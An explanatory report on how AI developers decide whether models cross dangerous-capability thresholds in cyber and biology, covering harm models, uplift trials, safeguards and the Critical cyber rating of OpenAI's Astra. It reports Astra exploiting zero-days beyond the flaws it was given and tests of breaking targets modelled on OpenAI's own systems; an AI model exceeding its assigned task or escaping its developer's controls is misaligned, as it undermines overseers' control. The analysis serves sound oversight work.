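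Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for global spending on cybersecurity. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024, about a thirtieth of the baseline. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound because it covers only reported losses.

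The larger figure is a better guide to the total cost, but it does not fit the formula well because it includes what companies spend on defence whether or not an attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues still divide the whole $500 billion among ten types of successful attack. They chose the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm for each type so that the total would come to $500 billion, and they state that these are their own illustrative assumptions.

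All the results are proportional to the baseline. For a publicly available model at the level of Mythos Preview, the central estimate is $67.9 billion a year in extra harm. The estimate is $13.6 billion with the low baseline and $135.8 billion with the high one.

### One pathway worked through

The largest of the ten types is ransomware and network takeover at large companies.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
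|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion |
| Added by AI | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

The 5,000 extra attempts are an assumed 10% increase. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%, and that uncertainty alone would put the extra harm between $5 billion and $18 billion. The estimate also depends on how the model is released. It is $12 billion for public access, $24 billion for downloadable weights, and about $108 million if only vetted customers can use the model.

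The table applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, which in effect assumes that the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts carry on without AI. If they used the model too, there would be 55,000 attempts with a 60% chance of success, causing $132 billion in harm. AI's share would then be $32 billion, not $12 billion. Making the same change for all six types of attack in which AI raises the success rate would increase the overall estimate from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion. A different assumption about who uses AI would thus change the estimate more than resolving many of the disputes over individual inputs would.

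Taking the success rate from a simulated network also produces an odd result. GPT-5.5 completed 2 out of 10 runs, so the calculation gives the attackers it helps a 20% chance of success, well below the 50% for criminals without AI. The gap arises because the 20% comes from a test and the 50% from an assumption about real crime. A model could lower the success rate among the attackers it helps by drawing in less skilled people, but that isn't the cause here.

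The 50% baseline also conflicts with the 8.4% that Anterola and colleagues get by multiplying step-by-step estimates. The step probabilities they borrowed match SaferAI's baseline for ransomware gangs attacking small companies without AI. AI may therefore account for at least part of the unexplained gap between 8.4% and Mythos Preview's 60%, although the targets differ too. If 8.4% were the right baseline for large companies, the $100 billion in the first row of the table would fall to about $17 billion.

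### From expected harm to a proposed threshold

Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion a year, a figure they take from American state laws on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds this figure across the whole range of baselines. To bring the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

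But $1 billion is 0.2% of the baseline, so a model could add more than that by helping slightly with ordinary fraud. In the same calculation, even a model that never completes The Last Ones adds $49.9 billion. A $1 billion limit would therefore not separate Mythos Preview from much weaker models. California's law also applies the limit to a single incident rather than to a year's total.

The lowest threshold Anterola and colleagues propose is a test result, a completion rate on The Last Ones that is distinguishable from zero. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws without help and breaking into hardened targets. They say the lowest threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed, because it is based on the first observed completions of a whole attack. The harm calculation helps explain why completions matter, but it does not determine the threshold.

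The calculation also leaves out the benefit to defenders, which makes its total too high if defenders use the same models well. When Anterola and colleagues assumed that better defence cancels three-quarters of the extra harm from high-volume crime, the total fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Even if defenders cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain from more sophisticated attacks.

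### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence in biology for a comparable estimate. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to check some estimates against surveys, breach reports and insurance claims. Experts can estimate the number of attempted sophisticated biological attacks, the chance of completing one and the harm it would cause, but these attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against past cases.

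No available test measures the chance of success either. Anterola and colleagues found none that met all three of their conditions: leading models had not already mastered it, several organisations had validated it, and it covered the whole process from planning to delivery. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest, but other researchers cannot repeat them. In these trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group. With Opus 4.5, the figure was 1.97, just below a signal level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without confidence intervals, these changes could be due to chance.

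The paper describes what a threshold would require but does not set one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of simulated results. The help would also have to be concentrated in the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill, and no suitable estimates exist for those stages.

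This last condition is essential because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together. If a model doubles the chance of success at the planning stage alone, it doubles the chance for the whole attack, however hard the other stages are. But if that chance was one in a million, it is now only two in a million. A tiny absolute increase could therefore cross a threshold based on a ratio. Basing the threshold on the absolute increase instead would require a baseline that nobody can measure.

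### Linked steps and misleading precision

Both calculations multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps, so experts have to estimate each step's probability for attackers who have completed all the earlier steps. Those attackers are likely to be more skilled than average, and an expert who forgets this will underestimate the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

Suppose half of all gangs have a 90% chance of success at each of an attack's five steps and the other half have a 30% chance. The average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying the five averages gives 8%. But the skilled gangs complete the attack 59% of the time and the unskilled ones almost never do, so the true rate is about 30%. SaferAI's researchers asked experts to assume success at the previous step, which should reduce this error. But they counted each step as either a success or a failure, so their method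 gives an intruder who leaves obvious traces the same chance at the next step as one who gets in unnoticed.

A precise figure can hide how uncertain an estimate is. Anterola and colleagues give a central estimate of $67.90 billion, although its largest inputs are assumptions and the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten. They also did not run the simulation in the sixth step of SaferAI's method, so the estimate has no range showing the combined uncertainty of all its inputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores" and notes that one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios, which a single number may not represent well.

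Averages can also hide rare disasters. A model that adds $1 billion in damage every year has the same expected harm as one that adds a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster, but a regulator might reasonably treat them very differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* accepts that its experts probably could not judge such extremes by intuition, and suggests modelling them separately.

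### The case for stating the numbers

The main reply to these objections is that a threshold described in words relies on similar assumptions without stating them. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase harm is very hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and later figures show no change, researchers know that the model needs correcting.

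The published figures support the first part of this argument, that numbers make disagreements visible. The pilot traced its experts' disagreement to a specific question, whether solving puzzles prepares someone for real malware work. Anyone can recalculate the ransomware pathway by assuming that existing criminals use AI, or by replacing the 50% success rate with 8.4%. Two people arguing about whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" would have a much harder time discovering that they disagreed about who uses AI.

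Correcting the numbers is harder. The ransomware pathway implies 25,000 successful attacks on large companies each year, at $4 million each, and researchers could compare those figures with insurance and breach records. But a $68 billion rise would be hard to detect when the total could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, unless someone measured cybercrime the same way every year. In biology, researchers could revise individual estimates after laboratory trials, but they would have no record of attacks to test the total against.

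## Deciding when the evidence is unclear

Benchmarks, trials and harm estimates often conflict. OpenAI's Astra passed some biology cut-offs and missed others, and AI models greatly improved novices' performance on written tasks but barely improved it in a laboratory. A developer with a finished model still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards that go with a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes in detail how developers run their tests, but leaves to future work any detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require more safeguards.

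### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, staff compile the results of automated tests into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI expects the group to weigh how reliable each test was, so a score above a cut-off does not by itself mean the model has crossed the threshold. If the group decides that it has, the group reviews a second report, on safeguards, and recommends whether to release the model.

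OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can accept any remaining risk, act without the group's participation, and appoint its members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, except in the marginal-risk cases that need both bodies' approval.

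Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council were responsible for approving the response when a model set off a warning. Later that year, the company said that its assessments include an explicit judgment about whether the risk is acceptable.

### Warning lines below the threshold

Developers can handle unclear evidence by setting a second, lower threshold at which they investigate and prepare. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber but completed none of the challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The results showed that the model was below that level, but not how far below, because it scored zero on those challenges.

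A warning line gives useful notice only if the gap between it and the real threshold is larger than the gain from one tested model to the next. Suppose the warning line is at 60 points and the real threshold is at 80. If each model gains 10 points, at least one will land between them. If each gains 30, a model at 55 will be followed by one at 85, which crosses both at once. Google's scores on hard cyber challenges rose about that steeply, from 6 solved by Gemini 2.5 to 11 out of 12 solved by Gemini 3 Pro.

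An alert threshold also stops being informative once models routinely cross it. Gemini 3.1 Pro set off the same alert in 2026 without reaching the critical level, and the alert alone could not show whether the newer model was closer to that level than Gemini 3 Pro had been. Google was still assessing new models against the critical level in October 2026, when it reported on Gemini 4 Argon. It limits the damage from a late warning by applying some safeguards during normal development, before a model reaches a critical level.

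### Re-testing after a set gain

A finding that a model is below a threshold goes out of date as the developer improves the model. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements made after the main training. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six because teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones.

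The earlier policy had also called for a safety buffer of six times effective compute. If tests show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, re-testing after a fourfold increase would still leave a margin of at least 1.5 times. If evaluators can't reliably estimate how far a model is from the threshold, the model might cross it between tests.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and it dropped the figure for the buffer from its new policy. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

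Re-testing on a fixed schedule has a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished The Last Ones, but Mythos Preview finished it two months later. A developer that tested every six months could have missed the change.

The companies now rely more on judgement about when to test. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also analyses the risks of any new release it considers significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. OpenAI tests any release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report does not cover. Both rules can lead to an assessment sooner than a fixed interval would, but they depend on the developer noticing that a model might be different before fully testing it.

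### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Developers can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they cannot show that it hasn't. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

Anthropic first applied these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them at the same time. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic had set two thresholds. It would consider the risk acceptable below the lower one and the model dangerous above the higher one.

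| Test | Lower line | Upper line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial (score relative to control group) | 2.8 times | 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | 50% | 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | 50% | 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

Opus 4 scored below the lower line on the trial, above the upper line on one virology task, and between the lines on the other. Anthropic decided that the trial result was too close to the lower line to rule out danger. That was reasonable, because the groups had only eight to ten people each. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score from the Opus 4 group would have put the result above the lower line.

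The trial's upper threshold was less useful. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would have required an impossible score of 125%. Anthropic had also set an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but the ratio alone could only support a finding that a model was safe or leave the question open.

Anthropic's decision about Sonnet 4 involved a lot of judgement. Both of the model's virology scores fell between the lower and upper lines, where Anthropic said a model needed further evaluation. Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold, partly because outside experts found it similar to the previous model and clearly weaker than Opus 4. A developer that required every test to rule out danger would have given both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 the stronger safeguards.

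Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge, and how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world. Every participant in the trial made critical mistakes. The experts who questioned Opus 4 thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages, but found errors that would have stopped many real attackers. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also gave uncertainty as the reason for acting. The article reported that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

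Anthropic based its decision to protect Opus 4 partly on the test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also decided, after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it would protect its next most advanced model even if it had not found the protections necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them in use. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

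### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could research a subject in many steps, operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI defined the High threshold as the ability to provide such help.

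The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that the company could not be sure the model had this ability, but that releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

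The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, whose author also writes the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, says the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without rating it High. If the comparison is right, the rating may have changed because OpenAI became more cautious or because the product had more tools, rather than because the underlying model knew much more biology.

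In August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, in almost the same words and again without definitive evidence. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, built mainly for programming, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI again said it lacked definitive evidence but could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The model never finished The Last Ones, but that does not refute the rating, because a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

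### What a precautionary rating leaves unknown

Precaution makes sense even when a model has probably not crossed the threshold. Suppose safeguards would cost a developer and its users $10 million, and would prevent $500 million in expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If the developer applied them to ten models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, on average nine would turn out not to need them, but applying them to all ten would still have been right given the risk.

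A precautionary rating therefore shows outsiders only that the developer thought the chance was too high to ignore. The ratings of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent do not prove that AI could help novices make biological weapons in 2025, nor does the lack of definitive evidence show that the models were safe.

Later research has not settled the question in biology. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial but still found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, more than a year after it first used the rating.

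The safeguards also make the question harder to answer. If nobody uses a protected model to build a weapon, that could be because the model wasn't capable enough, because the safeguards worked, or because nobody tried. A developer that has already paid for safeguards also has less reason to fund an expensive study of whether it needed them.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger and help persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says its own uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders. A company can decide to be cautious based on a 10% chance of danger, but persuading a competitor or a legislature to accept large costs on the same evidence is much harder.

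### The costs of acting late and early

If a developer acts too late, people can misuse the model until the company notices and responds, and effective filters can take months to build. Both companies try to shorten this delay by starting early. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if it has not formally decided that the model has crossed it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers may also apply safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result, then finish testing while a limited group uses the model. This does not work for weights people have already downloaded.

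Acting too early mainly burdens people with legitimate uses. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 included classifiers. These are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block those that appear to help with biological weapons. Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 10 million are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 90% of these and 0.1% of the rest. It would block 9 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

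The harmless requests would come disproportionately from people such as virologists and vaccine researchers, whose questions most resemble an attacker's. Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of use and the classifiers to add only moderately to its computing costs. It exempts some vetted organisations from certain blocks but continues to monitor them. In February 2026, it said it had put all the safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and in its current policy it promises to keep them at least as strong.

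Early ratings may also make a threshold less meaningful. If a developer gives every leading model the same rating, the rating doesn't help people tell which models are more dangerous. People may come to see it as routine, especially if no harm follows, and pay less attention when a developer has much stronger evidence. A developer could avoid much of this by separately publishing its decision about safeguards and its estimate of how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold.

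The balance changes at higher thresholds because a company can often build the safeguards for High without giving up the product, whereas a Critical rating obliges OpenAI to halt development for a time. If a halt costs fifty times as much as the High safeguards, the same $500 million in expected harm would not justify it at any probability. The harm at Critical should be much greater, which strengthens the case for halting, but the company also has far more to lose by admitting doubt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

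### Developers judging their own models

The companies that make all these decisions earn money by releasing models. A company can reach a convenient answer without lying, since it chooses the tests, decides when to stop testing and interprets results that fall between two thresholds. Competition adds to the commercial pressure. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its own safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival.

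The precautionary ratings are some evidence against this objection, because OpenAI and Anthropic accepted burdens that their test results did not clearly require. But those burdens were manageable. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the requirements at higher levels would be very hard for one company to meet alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

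Companies can reduce the pressure internally. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers separate the people who test models from those who build them, and that some may also separate testers from those who make the final decision. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, which makes it harder to adjust them after seeing an unwelcome result. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in 2025 that seven of the twelve companies it rated scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Companies could fill these gaps quickly, since other industries have long had such roles.

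The other proposed answer is to use outside evaluators. SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off and published results, including for GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. These groups can contradict a developer's account of what a model can do, but they do not decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and they usually depend on the developer for access before release. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing of capabilities only if it thinks a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible".

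Anthropic's current policy provides for a different kind of check, in which outsiders review the company's reasoning. The company must get a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

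The reviewers see nearly everything in the report, since Anthropic can remove material only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish their disagreements and criticise what Anthropic has kept from the public, but they can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size. Readers could therefore learn that a reviewer disagrees with Anthropic without seeing all the evidence behind the disagreement.

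The review also normally comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and decided what to do. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and describes the practice as an experiment.

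Some evidence has to stay secret no matter who reviews it. Anthropic does not publish certain biological test results and cut-offs, though it shares its complete assessment with its outside testers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and gives the company only general findings. Outsiders also have trouble checking the safeguards that follow a decision. The AI Lab Watch author called OpenAI's standard for High security so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

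## How OpenAI judged its Astra model Critical for cyber

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later, it released the model with its strongest cyber functions restricted.

### Four weeks of partial pauses

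The August announcement followed a few days of internal tests. OpenAI wrote that the results, together with expert assessments, showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in programming by AI agents. It had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. For Astra, OpenAI tightened security, monitored all the model's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused any internal activity that did not meet the new security requirements.

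Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework is stricter and requires a halt until the company has specified the safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused. It had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

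Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. The duty applies once a model reaches Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that level. By then, it had written the new safeguards. A developer could exploit this rule to keep training by delaying its formal conclusion that a model is Critical. OpenAI's delay was short, and the company added restrictions during it. The framework also requires extra safeguards for any model the company expects to reach Critical.

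### The benchmark scores

A model reaches Critical if it either develops zero-day attacks on many hardened, critical systems (the zero-day condition) or, when given a general goal, carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets (the whole-attack condition).

OpenAI ran six automated tests. The scores come from the system card and from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
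|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer flaws in the same component | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two browser components | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
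| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench around V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. A model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and earns credit for each stage it completes toward running its own code on the target. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws, with occasional human hints. By September, Astra had a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

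Astra can score 100% without succeeding on every attempt, because the test allows five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any works. A model that succeeded in 70% of its attempts on every flaw would have about a 90% chance of scoring 100%.

The larger problem is contamination, which is why OpenAI built the newer version from recent flaws. Astra's drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure the effect of contamination, because the two tests are scored differently. The original test gives partial credit and combines five attempts. The newer score is how often the model got as far as running its own code. It must be an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. OpenAI also warned that some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

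Comparing the two models on the newer test is more informative. Astra scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI noted that the test's 300-turn limit had lowered the older model's score. With fewer limits, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, making Astra's score a little over three times as high. That is still a large gain on flaws neither model is likely to have memorised. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks, although it had been asked only to exploit the flaws it was given.

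The improvement in finding flaws is less consistent. On SEC-Bench Pro, Astra scored only six percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the older model's 79.1% left limited room to improve. On Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were zero-days, Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI does not rely on the software in that test as its main protection, so these results do not show that Astra could escape OpenAI's systems.

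OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for its High threshold, CVE-Bench and an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges, because both were saturated. It replaced a third test, VulnLMP, with the newer automated tests and expert-led work.

OpenAI published no cut-off for Critical on any of the cyber tests, but gave one for every biology test in the same document. Under its framework, automated tests have indicative thresholds set in advance, so the company may have used unpublished ones. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. They also cannot use the Astra scores to judge how close later models are to Critical. These include GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that OpenAI released on 22 September and rated High for cyber.

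### The expert-led tests

The automated tests use selected flaws or simplified targets. To find out what Astra could do against real defences, OpenAI's security experts had it work on widely used software in a laboratory, including a browser and an operating system's kernel, or core. They gave the model a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools. It could search the web and use up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that work on parts of a task. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

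Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to confine harmful web content, and ran commands on the computer. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

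These are strong results because the flaws were unknown and the software was real. But OpenAI withheld the products' names and configurations because some users may not yet have installed a fix, so outsiders cannot check how well defended the targets were. OpenAI's accounts of the operating-system attack also differ. On 1 September, it wrote that Astra had combined multiple flaws, while the system card describes the finished attack as using one. Astra gained full control in both accounts, so the difference does not affect the conclusion much.

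OpenAI did not report how many attempts failed or how GPT-5.6 Sol performed on the same targets. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but researchers would need those results to estimate how often an attacker would succeed or how much of the ability was new.

### Irregular's outside test

Irregular tested Astra independently on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current software and hardware. The model receives a goal, such as gaining access to certain data, and no one has planted a flaw for it to find. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

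| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 challenges | 0 of 7 challenges |

The difficulty ratings did not predict results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite challenges seem harder, because Astra failed all seven, and it would have had only a 3% chance of doing so if it solved them as often as the Hard ones. But a model with a 20% success rate would fail all seven about one time in five, so the result does not show that Astra cannot solve Elite challenges.

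Irregular reported that Astra had found and exploited zero-days in real products. One attack let it run commands on a widely used database server. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change text messages that it only had permission to read. Astra also exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would otherwise have had to bypass too.

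Astra also improved at whole operations. Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It scored 52% on evading detection, barely above Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed were not enough to successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

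### The evidence against each part of the definition

OpenAI did not state which of the two conditions Astra met. Its plain-language summary corresponds to the zero-day condition but is somewhat looser. According to the summary, Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The condition itself requires the systems to be critical, the exploits to cover all severity levels, and the model to work without human intervention.

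| Part of the zero-day condition | Evidence that Astra meets it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Successful attacks on a browser, an operating system and a database | Little |
| All severity levels | Flaws ranging from altered text messages to full control of a computer | No breakdown of results by severity |
| Many systems | Several products across OpenAI's and Irregular's tests | Only two hardened targets described in detail |
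| Hardened systems | The browser's official release and a hardened kernel | No successes against what Irregular calls "fully hardened targets" |
| Real-world critical systems | Widely used software | No reported attack on systems such as industrial controls |
| No human intervention | Experts gave no ideas or direction | Experts noticed the browser's missing protections and set a second task |

The human help was minor, since someone who asked for an attack on the official release at the start might not have had to step in again. The meaning of "critical" is more debatable. A flaw in a popular browser could affect a vast number of people, but a browser is not critical in the way a power station's control system is. The framework gives military and industrial systems as examples of what attackers might reach with such a model.

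The evidence for the whole-attack condition was weaker when OpenAI made its decision. In the expert-led tests, Astra started from a general goal, but breaking into one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. CyScenarioBench covers longer operations, but Irregular did not describe the benchmark's targets as hardened or Astra's strategies as new. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range comes closer to meeting the definition, but that network had no active defenders, and AISI published the result three months after the release. OpenAI needed to establish only one of the conditions.

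### What "hardened" and "many" mean

Irregular's result conflicts with OpenAI's conclusion only if both companies mean the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI applied the word to a browser with its normal protections and to an operating system in a hardened configuration. Irregular did not define "fully hardened". If Irregular meant systems with unusually strong protection, Astra could fail against those and still meet OpenAI's definition. If it meant any product with all standard protections switched on, OpenAI observed an ability that Irregular did not.

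The test conditions could explain such a difference. OpenAI let Astra work on one browser for 41 hours in total, with web access and many subagents. Irregular's tests had no public internet access and covered 226 challenges, so each challenge probably received less effort. Scores can rise with larger computing budgets, so the more intensive test would probably reveal more capability.

The looser reading of "hardened" fits the Critical threshold better, provided that OpenAI described its targets accurately. The definition does not say "fully hardened", and a current browser that sandboxes web content is hardened in the ordinary sense of the word. There is still a good case for a strict reading, because OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so "hardened" in the Critical threshold presumably requires something stronger. If it means the best-defended systems in use,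 Irregular's evidence counts against the rating.

The "many" requirement is harder to meet, because OpenAI described successful attacks on only two hardened targets. Its launch announcement mentions "hardened browsers" in the plural but gives no count. Irregular's tests on the database, the phone and the other products show that Astra's skills extended beyond browsers and operating systems, but Irregular did not consider these products fully hardened.

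However, no evaluator can test every critical system, so any conclusion about many systems has to rest on a sample. If Astra could break only a third of comparable products, it would succeed against two randomly chosen ones about 11% of the time. This supports OpenAI's inference that the ability is general, but only weakly, because the company chose the targets and could have left out failures. It is reasonable to conclude from the published evidence that Astra can defeat some hardened systems. It is plausible that it can defeat many, but that is an extrapolation.

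### How much the scores mattered

OpenAI attributed its conclusion to the whole investigation, but the expert demonstrations appear to have been decisive, because they directly tested whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in complete products with all their protections. The perfect ExploitBench score could not have settled the question, because the test starts from known flaws and may have been contaminated. Even without contamination, the score would have shown only that Astra could exploit flaws in one component.

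Google had no such demonstration for Gemini 3 Pro and rated it below its critical level despite high scores on single-skill challenges. If Astra had failed against the browser and the operating system, OpenAI might still have been unable to rule out Critical capabilities, but it would have had much less reason to conclude that the model had them.

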